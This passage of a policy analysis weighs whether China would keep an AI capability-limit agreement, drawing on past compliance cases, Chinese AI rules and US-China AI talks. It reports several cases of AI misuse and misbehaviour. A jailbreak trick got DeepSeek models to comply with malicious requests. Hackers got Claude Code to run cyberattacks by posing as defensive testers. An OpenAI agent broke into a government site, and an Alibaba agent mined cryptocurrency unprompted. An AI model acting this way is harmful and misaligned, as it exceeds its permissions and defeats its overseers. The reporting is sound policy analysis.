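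Some of China's subsidies break WTO rules, and others exploit gaps in them. The WTO bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using local goods. A member can challenge most other subsidies only by showing that they harmed it, which requires finding out who paid whom. China was supposed to report its subsidies regularly, but it didn't report any from its provinces and cities until 2016, almost 15 years after joining. Those governments spend heavily on subsidies. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that China spent at least 1.7 percent of its national income on industrial policy in 2019, compared with about 0.4 percent in the United States.

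Informal barriers are even harder to prove. An official may tell a foreign company in a private meeting that a licence depends on sharing its technology, and the company may keep quiet for fear of losing business. In late 2020, during a political dispute between China and Australia, ships carrying Australian coal waited for months off Chinese ports, although Beijing had published no ban. WTO members can challenge unwritten measures, but they have to prove the measures exist.

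As a party to these disputes, the Trade Representative is not neutral, and the United States has broken trade rules too. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that some of President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods were illegal. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body had stopped working the year before because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The ruling therefore never took effect. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should follow the spirit of the rules when the United States has disabled the appeals body.

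### The Phase One purchases

During the trade war, China made a promise that was much easier to check. In the "Phase One" deal of January 2020, it agreed to buy about $502 billion of American goods and services over two years, at least $200 billion more than it would have at 2017 levels. Both governments publish trade statistics, so anyone could follow the results month by month.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated in February 2022 that China had bought 57 percent of the promised total. That was less than it would have bought by staying at the 2017 level, so China had bought none of the extra $200 billion. It reached 83 percent of the target for farm products but only 37 percent for energy.

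The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. It began to spread around the world within weeks of the signing and stopped most Chinese tourists from travelling to America. The long grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, which began in 2019 after two crashes, also hurt aircraft sales. But the pandemic did much less damage to trade in goods than to tourism. China's total imports of goods fell by only about 1 percent in 2020 and rose by about 30 percent in 2021, so Chinese buyers were still spending heavily abroad.

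The target was also unrealistic. American exporters would have had to increase their sales enormously in two years, while both governments kept most of their trade-war tariffs. The agreement said purchases would depend on commercial considerations, which gave Beijing an excuse if prices or demand were unfavourable. It's hard to tell whether China chose not to meet the target or could never have met it, but the deal fits the pattern sceptics describe, in which China signs an ambitious text and then delivers much less.

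China did better on other parts of the same agreement. It eased several barriers to American food and opened its financial sector further to foreign firms, partly because it already wanted to. Officials could make these changes by altering rules, while the purchases depended on thousands of companies finding things worth buying.

The United States did little about the shortfall. The deal let either side impose penalties if consultations failed, but the Biden administration mostly kept the existing tariffs and asked China to do better. Washington opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended.

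### Which case is most like a limit on AI?

| Promise | Could outsiders measure the conduct? | Who fell short? | What happened after exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on CFC-11 | Yes, but it took about five years | Small private firms, under weak supervision | Beijing protested, then cracked down, and emissions fell |
| No commercial hacking | Only the intrusions that somebody detected | State agencies, according to the United States | Hacking fell under threat of sanctions, then revived |
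| WTO rules | Written rules, yes; subsidies and private pressure, poorly | Central and local governments | China changed many of the policies it lost cases over, but kept its wider industrial policy |
| Phase One purchases | Yes, every month | The central government, though the pandemic contributed | Purchases never caught up |

China missed its Phase One commitments by a wide margin, even though they were the easiest of the four promises to monitor. It had little reason to fear the consequences, since most of the American tariffs were already in place. With CFC-11, China had little to lose by complying once the world had noticed the violations. The gas had no strategic value, the offenders were minor companies, and a public scandal threatened China's standing in a treaty that had paid it well.

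Beijing's response also depended on who was breaking the rule. It acted against foam makers within months of the first scientific paper, but it has never admitted that its own agencies stole trade secrets. Beijing might therefore harshly punish a company that secretly exceeded an AI limit. If the government itself had ordered the work, publicity alone would probably achieve little.

Of China's past promises, the hacking pledge most closely resembles a limit on AI development. Keeping it meant giving up something the government badly wanted for economic growth and competition with the United States. The forbidden conduct was secret and looked much like conduct that remained legal, just as a forbidden training run might look like permitted work in the same data centre. The result is a bad sign for an AI agreement that relies on trust, although the initial fall in hacking suggests Beijing responds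 to a credible threat.

The hacking pledge is an imperfect guide to how China would treat an AI agreement. Washington said it already didn't steal secrets for American companies, so the pledge required no new sacrifice from the United States, whereas a mutual AI limit would require both countries to give something up. China could also pause its hacking without losing anything, because the secrets would still be there later, while a country that paused its AI development might fear falling behind for good. On the other hand, inspectors would have more to look for under an AI agreement, because a frontier model requires large amounts of chips and electricity, while a few people with laptops can steal a company's designs.

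The CFC-11 case is the better guide to how Beijing might police its own companies. Chinese officials went to the 16 plants that produced the raw material because they couldn't watch every foam maker. Under an AI agreement, they could similarly track chips. But illegal CFC-11 drifted to foreign sensors, while a training run gives off no chemical that would identify it from abroad.

The ozone layer could also withstand a slow response. Emissions began to rise around 2013, and Montzka and colleagues reported the increase in 2018, when most of the harm was still avoidable. But the crackdown couldn't recover the gas already in new foam, which will leak for years. Similarly, China could keep using a secretly trained model after closing the project that made it. The United States is only seven or eight months ahead in AI, so a five-year delay in detecting a breach would be far too long.

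## What has China said and done about AI safety?

Chinese leaders now say publicly that humans could lose control of AI. But China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services may show the public, and its leading companies publish much less than the top American ones about whether their models are dangerous. Rules deserve more weight as evidence than speeches, which commit a government to almost nothing, because rules cost companies money and somebody has to enforce them.

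### What Chinese leaders have said

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that contained no promises an outsider could check. In it, China called for AI to stay under human control, for testing based on how risky a system is, and for a bigger role for developing countries. China also objected to blocs formed to hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American export controls.

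Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They agreed to study the risks together and to encourage developers to be more open. The declaration isn't binding and sets no limits. China didn't sign the ministerial statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, but it signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

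The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is longer but no stricter. According to Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan describes AI as an "international public good" that also brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". China proposed cooperation on data, energy, technical standards and risk assessment in the plan. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day.

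That organisation is now close to starting work. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

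Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO can deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, training officials, coordinating technical standards and supporting open-source software. None of these tasks involves limiting what members may build or inspecting what they have built. A member can leave on a year's notice. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules, but they wouldn't restrain the United States, which hasn't joined.

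Xi's own language became more specific in 2026. In a speech in Shanghai the day after the signing, he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant work to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He repeated the point about human control beside President Trump at the White House on 24 September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). By China's account of that meeting, Xi also told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). These statements don't commit China to a threshold, a deadline or an inspection.

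Xi's meaning of "control" is not obvious. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Chinese officials have used the word for political control, cybersecurity and reliance on domestic technology. But she thinks "loss of control" probably means AI systems misbehaving, and the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change of emphasis, since Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of a speech. She suggests that Chinese models are now good enough for the danger to seem closer, and that a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to sound responsible.

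Both could be true. Either way, the statements make it harder to argue that Beijing regards AI safety as an American trick, even though its foreign ministry called Amodei's proposals fear-mongering. But the statements are weak evidence that China would accept a limit. In the Shanghai speech, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He praised open source too, which is hard to combine with strict control over who has powerful models.

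### What the rules cover

China's main binding rule on chatbots took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion, it must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. Several hundred services have done so. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and commercial misconduct make up most of the rest. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse. The model must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable questions, so a developer can't pass by building a model that avoids politics altogether.

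The rule doesn't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. This exemption makes sense for censorship, because an unreleased chatbot can't spread forbidden opinions. But it also exempts powerful models kept inside the company that trained them, which are the most important ones for a capability limit to cover.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible mark and hidden data in the file. The aim is to stop fraud and false information.

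China addresses the risk of losing control of AI mainly through guidance. A government standards committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers the possibility that AI might act autonomously in ways that rival human control, and the revision added more on preventing AI from escaping human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The framework also covers the risk that AI could help people make weapons. The government is now writing more concrete rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. These rules are meant to leave decisions with the user.

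Recent legislation has added little. The Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, which took effect in January 2026, promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy in detail, points out in *AI Safety in China #23* that the article creates no new duties for developers.

In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but could still serve foreigners through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. In July, when such controls were only a rumour, Arcesati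 asked whether they would come from fear of dangerous AI or from a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home. The draft fits the second motive better, since foreigners could still misuse a model through an app.

| Measure | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security review (2023) | Yes, for public services | Political content, then discrimination and privacy |
| Labelling (2025) | Yes | Fraud and false information |
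| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | No | Broad, including loss of control and weapons |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | No new duties for developers | General support and oversight |
| Export controls (draft, October 2026) | Not yet final | Technology leaving China, and misuse |

None of these measures restricts how powerful a model a Chinese company may train for use in China. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials said in November 2026 they were preparing new safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment. Observers described the plan as one of the most comprehensive attempts anywhere to address AI escaping human control, but officials gave no date. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China had predicted in DigiChina's collection that Xi's speech would lead to more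 testing before release.

Chinese government advisers only recently began to treat loss of control of AI as urgent. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety tests (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*), but companies take part by invitation (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). When officials began work on another safety benchmark that July, they emphasised data leaks and false answers (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

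### What companies test and publish

Chinese developers publish much less about their safety tests and plans than the top American developers do. Before releasing a major model, the American developers usually publish the results of tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or escape oversight. They also publish frameworks that explain what they will do if a model becomes dangerous.

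The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on safety. In July 2025 it found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, got failing grades. By December the institute had raised them to a D and given Alibaba a D minus. America's Meta and xAI also got a D, so the biggest gap was between three American companies and everyone else.

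The institute warned against reading too much into the Chinese grades. It gives higher grades to companies that regulate themselves and share information, which Chinese companies have less reason to do because the state already regulates them. But this is a weaker excuse for the missing tests, because the state does not require them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the American frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides. Publishing a test result also doesn't oblige a company to act on it. But outsiders can at least see how dangerous an American developer thinks its model is, while for most Chinese models they have to assess the danger themselves.

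China has people with the expertise to test AI models for severe risks, though they mostly work outside the companies that build the best models. Concordia AI runs a platform that tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it the first Chinese platform to focus on catastrophic risks. A second version came out in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia on a framework for managing such risks, and in July 2025 it published tests of many models for deception, self-replication and help with weapons.

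Weak safeguards in Chinese models are a related problem. When a US government testing centre used a common trick to get round models' safeguards in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre had a motive to make American AI look better, but the Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control as a low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against misuse for hacking.

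Weak safeguards matter more because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download a model, remove its safeguards and share the altered version, and the developer can't recall it. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers respond that open weights also let defenders inspect and adapt a model.

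Chinese companies have made promises too. In 2024, Zhipu joined an international pledge to publish a plan for severe risks by February 2025. It missed the deadline, as did France's Mistral. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, organised by a government-backed industry alliance, to test their models and protect them from misuse. Neither pledge had penalties. Zhipu's failure suggests that a voluntary promise from a Chinese company is about as reliable as one from a second-tier Western company.

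### Does the diplomacy serve other ends?

Sceptics think China's safety diplomacy is mainly a way to gain technology and influence. Dodge and Hochberg call WAICO a "parallel-institution play", meant to compete with the British and American institutes that test frontier models. On this view, Beijing uses the language of cooperation to build a body whose rules it can write.

The point about influence is well supported. Schaefer also describes WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO looks mostly like a way to group projects China already runs with individual countries. She expects China to gain partners, support at the United Nations and customers for its models through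 WAICO. China's foreign ministry says that WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries.

There is less evidence that China is using WAICO to obtain technology. Almost all of WAICO's other members are behind China in AI, so technology will mostly flow from China to them. There is better evidence that China has sought technology through its direct talks with the United States, where Chinese diplomats complained about export controls, according to McGuire.

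Sceptics also contrast China's words about safety with what Chinese companies and hackers do to American AI. Companies can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American systems, and China replied that Washington wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)).

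If Anthropic is right, leading Chinese companies used deception to break rules they had accepted, and did so on a large scale. That is a reason not to rely on those companies' word, but it is weaker evidence about Beijing. The rules were an American company's terms of service, not promises by the Chinese government, and nobody has shown publicly that officials ordered the copying. But officials haven't stopped it either, even though Washington has complained. Van Diepen said of Chinese missile exporters that long neglect becomes a choice, and the same may come to be true here.

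The espionage case involves the state more directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, and about four of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September, less than two months after Li Qiang presented the action plan.

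Anthropic's attribution is hard to check because the company published few of the technical traces that other security companies use to identify a hacker. Even if the attribution is correct, spying on a foreign government breaks no agreement with the United States. Stealing a chemical company's secrets for a Chinese competitor would break the 2015 hacking pledge, but Anthropic didn't establish what the hackers wanted the information for. The case would still show that a Chinese agency was willing to let an AI system attack foreign computers with little supervision while Chinese leaders were calling for human control. A promise that depended on the restraint of China's security services would therefore need strong checks.

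In *Red Lines* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS concludes more broadly that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as a tool of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. That may well be right, but a government can want AI for power and still fear losing control of it. The Party might have more reason to fear that than most governments, since it tolerates no rival power at home.

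### Concern and the power to enforce

Those who hope for an agreement reply that Beijing's domestic rules are real evidence. China regulated chatbots nationally before the United States did, even though this somewhat burdened its own companies, and it enforces the rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products. The regulator can also discipline big companies, and in 2022 it fined Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, about $1.2 billion for mishandling data.

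Chinese companies can also switch off a feature together when the authorities care enough. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, several of the most popular chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs so that students couldn't use them to cheat. The restriction lasted only a few days and did the companies little harm, but they all accepted it even though they compete fiercely.

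China's AI rules are strong evidence that it can enforce limits on AI, but much weaker evidence that it is concerned about catastrophic risk. Most of the binding rules protect the Communist Party's control over information, which it would want even if AI posed no such risk. Lu points out that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

Enforcement is also easier when the offence is public. A regulator can test a chatbot by asking it about Tiananmen Square, but a secret training run has no public output to check. Still, few companies can train frontier models, and if one broke a capability limit on a large scale, the Chinese government couldn't plausibly claim for long that it was unable to stop the company.

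### What would carry over to a capability limit?

China has signed several AI texts that required almost nothing. These are shallow commitments in Downs and colleagues' sense, so signing them is poor evidence of whether China would accept a cap on its models.

Chinese companies would probably comply with a cap if Beijing accepted one and wanted them to. Through the registration system, a regulator already has a list of developers and experience in reviewing models. China would still have to extend its rules to unreleased models and train reviewers to recognise dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden opinions. A limit based on compute would be easier to introduce than one based on tests for dangerous capabilities, because few Chinese companies publish such tests.

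A secret government project would be a separate problem for American inspectors, because the espionage case suggests that the security services don't feel bound by what diplomats say about AI.

The standards that officials promised in November 2026 could provide better evidence. They will add little if they are voluntary or deal mainly with content. If they require companies to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, Beijing will have made a sacrifice for safety. An order to delay a leading Chinese model because it might help someone make a biological weapon would be even stronger evidence, since China would be giving up some of the progress it needs to catch up with the United States.

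## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The US says the two countries have also agreed to keep humans involved in other major military decisions. None of these promises limits how powerful an AI system either country may develop.

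### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called it "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the American government laboratory Sandia, described the results as modest.

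McGuire complains that China sent diplomats to Geneva to meet American technical experts. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Seth Center, the State Department official who led the American team, that China's "scripted" approach to diplomacy doesn't work for a subject as new and fluid as AI. But the article also reports that the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters, while China wanted to discuss AI in broader terms. Diplomats were a reasonable choice for that broader discussion. Several Chinese agencies also share responsibility for AI, which makes it harder for Washington to know whom to negotiate with.

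The two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on*), but more than two years after the first round in Geneva, they still hadn't held it.

The main result of this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to a timeline in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV.

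The United States gave up nothing by making the nuclear promise, because it had already adopted the same policy in 2022. China probably gave up little too, since Xi has spent years tightening his personal control over the armed forces and is unlikely to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see whether it is keeping the promise. The promise also doesn't cover AI systems that warn of attacks, so a human could order a launch because one had wrongly reported an incoming attack.

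### How the talks restarted

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May but gave no date for a meeting, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

American officials wanted at least one session devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in September. They also wanted a joint working group of officials with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate, which would have fixed the problem Center complained about. In early September, the session looked likely. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. But after many delays, the two governments added AI to the agenda of trade talks in New York between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

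In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that China's official news agency said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". Within a week, Xi had agreed to a channel for incidents. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two sides had already reached an understanding in principle on the idea in May.

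### Two accounts of the September agreement

The United States and China announced the results of Xi's visit in separate statements, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to both, the countries will hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another session due in November, and set up a channel for incidents.

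The two governments differ on what to call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua called it "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows how easily one government can announce that something was agreed and the other can then ignore it.

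The two countries have a more important disagreement about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the new arrangement mostly reflected the American approach, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

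China's statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The memorandum would cover military crises in general, but it could matter for AI if an automated system caused one.

### Is the incident channel working?

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the warning channel is running yet. Rudd said in early October that he understood it already was. On 10 November, according to Sputnik, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. Bessent's account is more reliable because he led the American side of the talks. Neither government appears to have said which officials would send or receive a warning, and there is no public report of anyone using the channel.

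The United States and China haven't publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security, and in November he spoke of "serious incidents".

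A recent case shows why a definition matters. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-data site without permission in June 2026. It isn't clear that the United States would have to tell China about a break-in in a third country, although China would surely want to know that AI agents were doing this.

CCTV also repeated a CNN report that a chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that American forces had prepared to board the ship before an officer checked the intelligence. If the ship had been Chinese, a warning might have prevented a crisis, but American forces would have been reluctant to admit the mistake to a rival.

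In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in the talks.

The maritime talks also show that a channel is of little use if one side won't use it during a crisis. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

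### Did the November dialogue meet?

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments had started a new round of dialogue, and that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go further than the general exchange of views they had announced in September.

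However, neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for November and didn't mention a meeting. Officials may have met privately or counted the presidents' conversation as the dialogue. If they simply missed the date, that would be a bad sign, because holding a meeting is about the easiest thing either government has promised.

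### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [superintelligence] makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

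A rule covering "any" decision would be much broader than one covering only "major" actions. Warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a human might react too slowly. The broader rule would restrict weapons like these once AI controlled them. The narrower rule would not, and it would let each government decide what counts as major. Bessent probably meant the narrower version, since he used it again later in the interview when he said no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

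Being "involved" could also mean several things. An officer might choose each target or approve a list of a thousand targets that an AI system had drawn up. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

China's official account doesn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two presidents also agree to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but Xinhua doesn't say whether the plan will cover AI.

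The agreement Bessent described may still be real. Governments often leave things out of these summaries, and the promise he described resembles the one Biden and Xi made in Lima. But Washington would find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing has not publicly acknowledged.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have tariffs and a trade truce to settle, and neither government seems to have announced a new AI agreement for the meeting. Trump's position leaves little room for a limit on AI development. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

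### Would a one-page deal be enough?

On 12 September, before Xi's visit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Fortune magazine that Trump and Xi should share the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal to avoid losing control of AI. "I don't think this is hard," he said. "This is like a one-page document."

The ChinaTechNews article objects that the two governments distrust each other too much. Four days before Altman's interview, American security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge, and China had threatened to retaliate if Washington punished them. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little more than a statement of principles from the summit and thought even a joint working group was unlikely. He said closer cooperation "might also need some accident or crisis".

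Length is a problem too. One page is enough for two presidents to say what they want, but not to define a training run, list the data centres that inspectors may enter, or settle what happens after a suspected breach. New START had a 165-page protocol, much of it about definitions, data exchanges and inspections. A short AI agreement would leave most of these details undecided, and they would determine how easy it was to cheat.

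Less than two weeks after Altman spoke, Trump and Xi reached a deal that fits on one page. The result was another meeting and a channel for incidents. Altman could fairly reply that presidents have to agree on the aim before officials can work out the details, and the 2015 hacking pledge shows that even a few sentences can change behaviour for a while when backed by a threat.

### What the promises require

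| Commitment | What China has to do | Could Washington tell if China broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (2023, revived in 2026) | Attend meetings | Yes, but not whether China was being candid |
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Leave the decision to a person | Almost certainly not |
| Incident channel (2026) | Report incidents, which neither side has publicly defined | Only if it learned of the incident another way |
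| Human involvement in major military actions (2026, by the American account) | Keep a person in the decision | Rarely, and probably only after an attack |

In the terms used earlier, these are a dialogue, an incident warning and two use limits. None of them includes inspections or penalties.

China has been willing to make agreements about AI with the United States, including one that Washington proposed, and it may now be asking for less in return. Beijing has often wanted looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. But a Chinese government adviser quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks this may no longer be necessary, because Chinese companies have released a series of impressive models since April. Consistent with this view, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November and called for closer coordination on AI safety, even though the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions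 three days earlier.

China's record so far is very weak evidence of whether it would obey a capability limit, because its promises require almost nothing that it would want to refuse. Breaking some of them, such as the military promises, might bring China an advantage, but outsiders would probably never see the breach. China also hasn't had a chance to turn down a serious American offer, because Trump doesn't want to limit American development. The lack of a capability limit is therefore as much the result of American policy as of Chinese reluctance.

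Abiri argues in Caixin that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Common rules for testing would be a better guide to China's intentions than an incident channel, as would the domestic standards that Chinese officials have promised.

The incident channel could provide some evidence sooner of whether China would keep an agreement. China has had AI accidents of its own. Alibaba disclosed last year that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. If something more serious happened inside a Chinese company and Beijing promptly warned Washington, it would be keeping a promise despite some embarrassment, though a capability limit would require a far greater sacrifice.

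## What reasons does Beijing have to comply or to cheat?

If China agreed to limit how powerful its AI could be, it would probably comply only while its leaders feared an open race more than they wanted a secret advantage. Outsiders can't observe how those leaders weigh the two, so they have to judge from speeches, essays by officials and scholars, and government spending.

### Why China might want a limit to hold

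Some dangers of AI would reach China no matter who caused them. If an American company let its AI systems design their own successors with little supervision and then lost control of the result, the escaped system could attack Chinese banks and power stations as easily as American ones. China therefore has a reason to avoid wrecking an agreement that restrains American developers.

That reason alone wouldn't stop China from cheating if it expected to get away with it, but fear of its own AI might. A secret Chinese project could escape human control too, especially if the people running it were in a hurry and couldn't ask outsiders for help.

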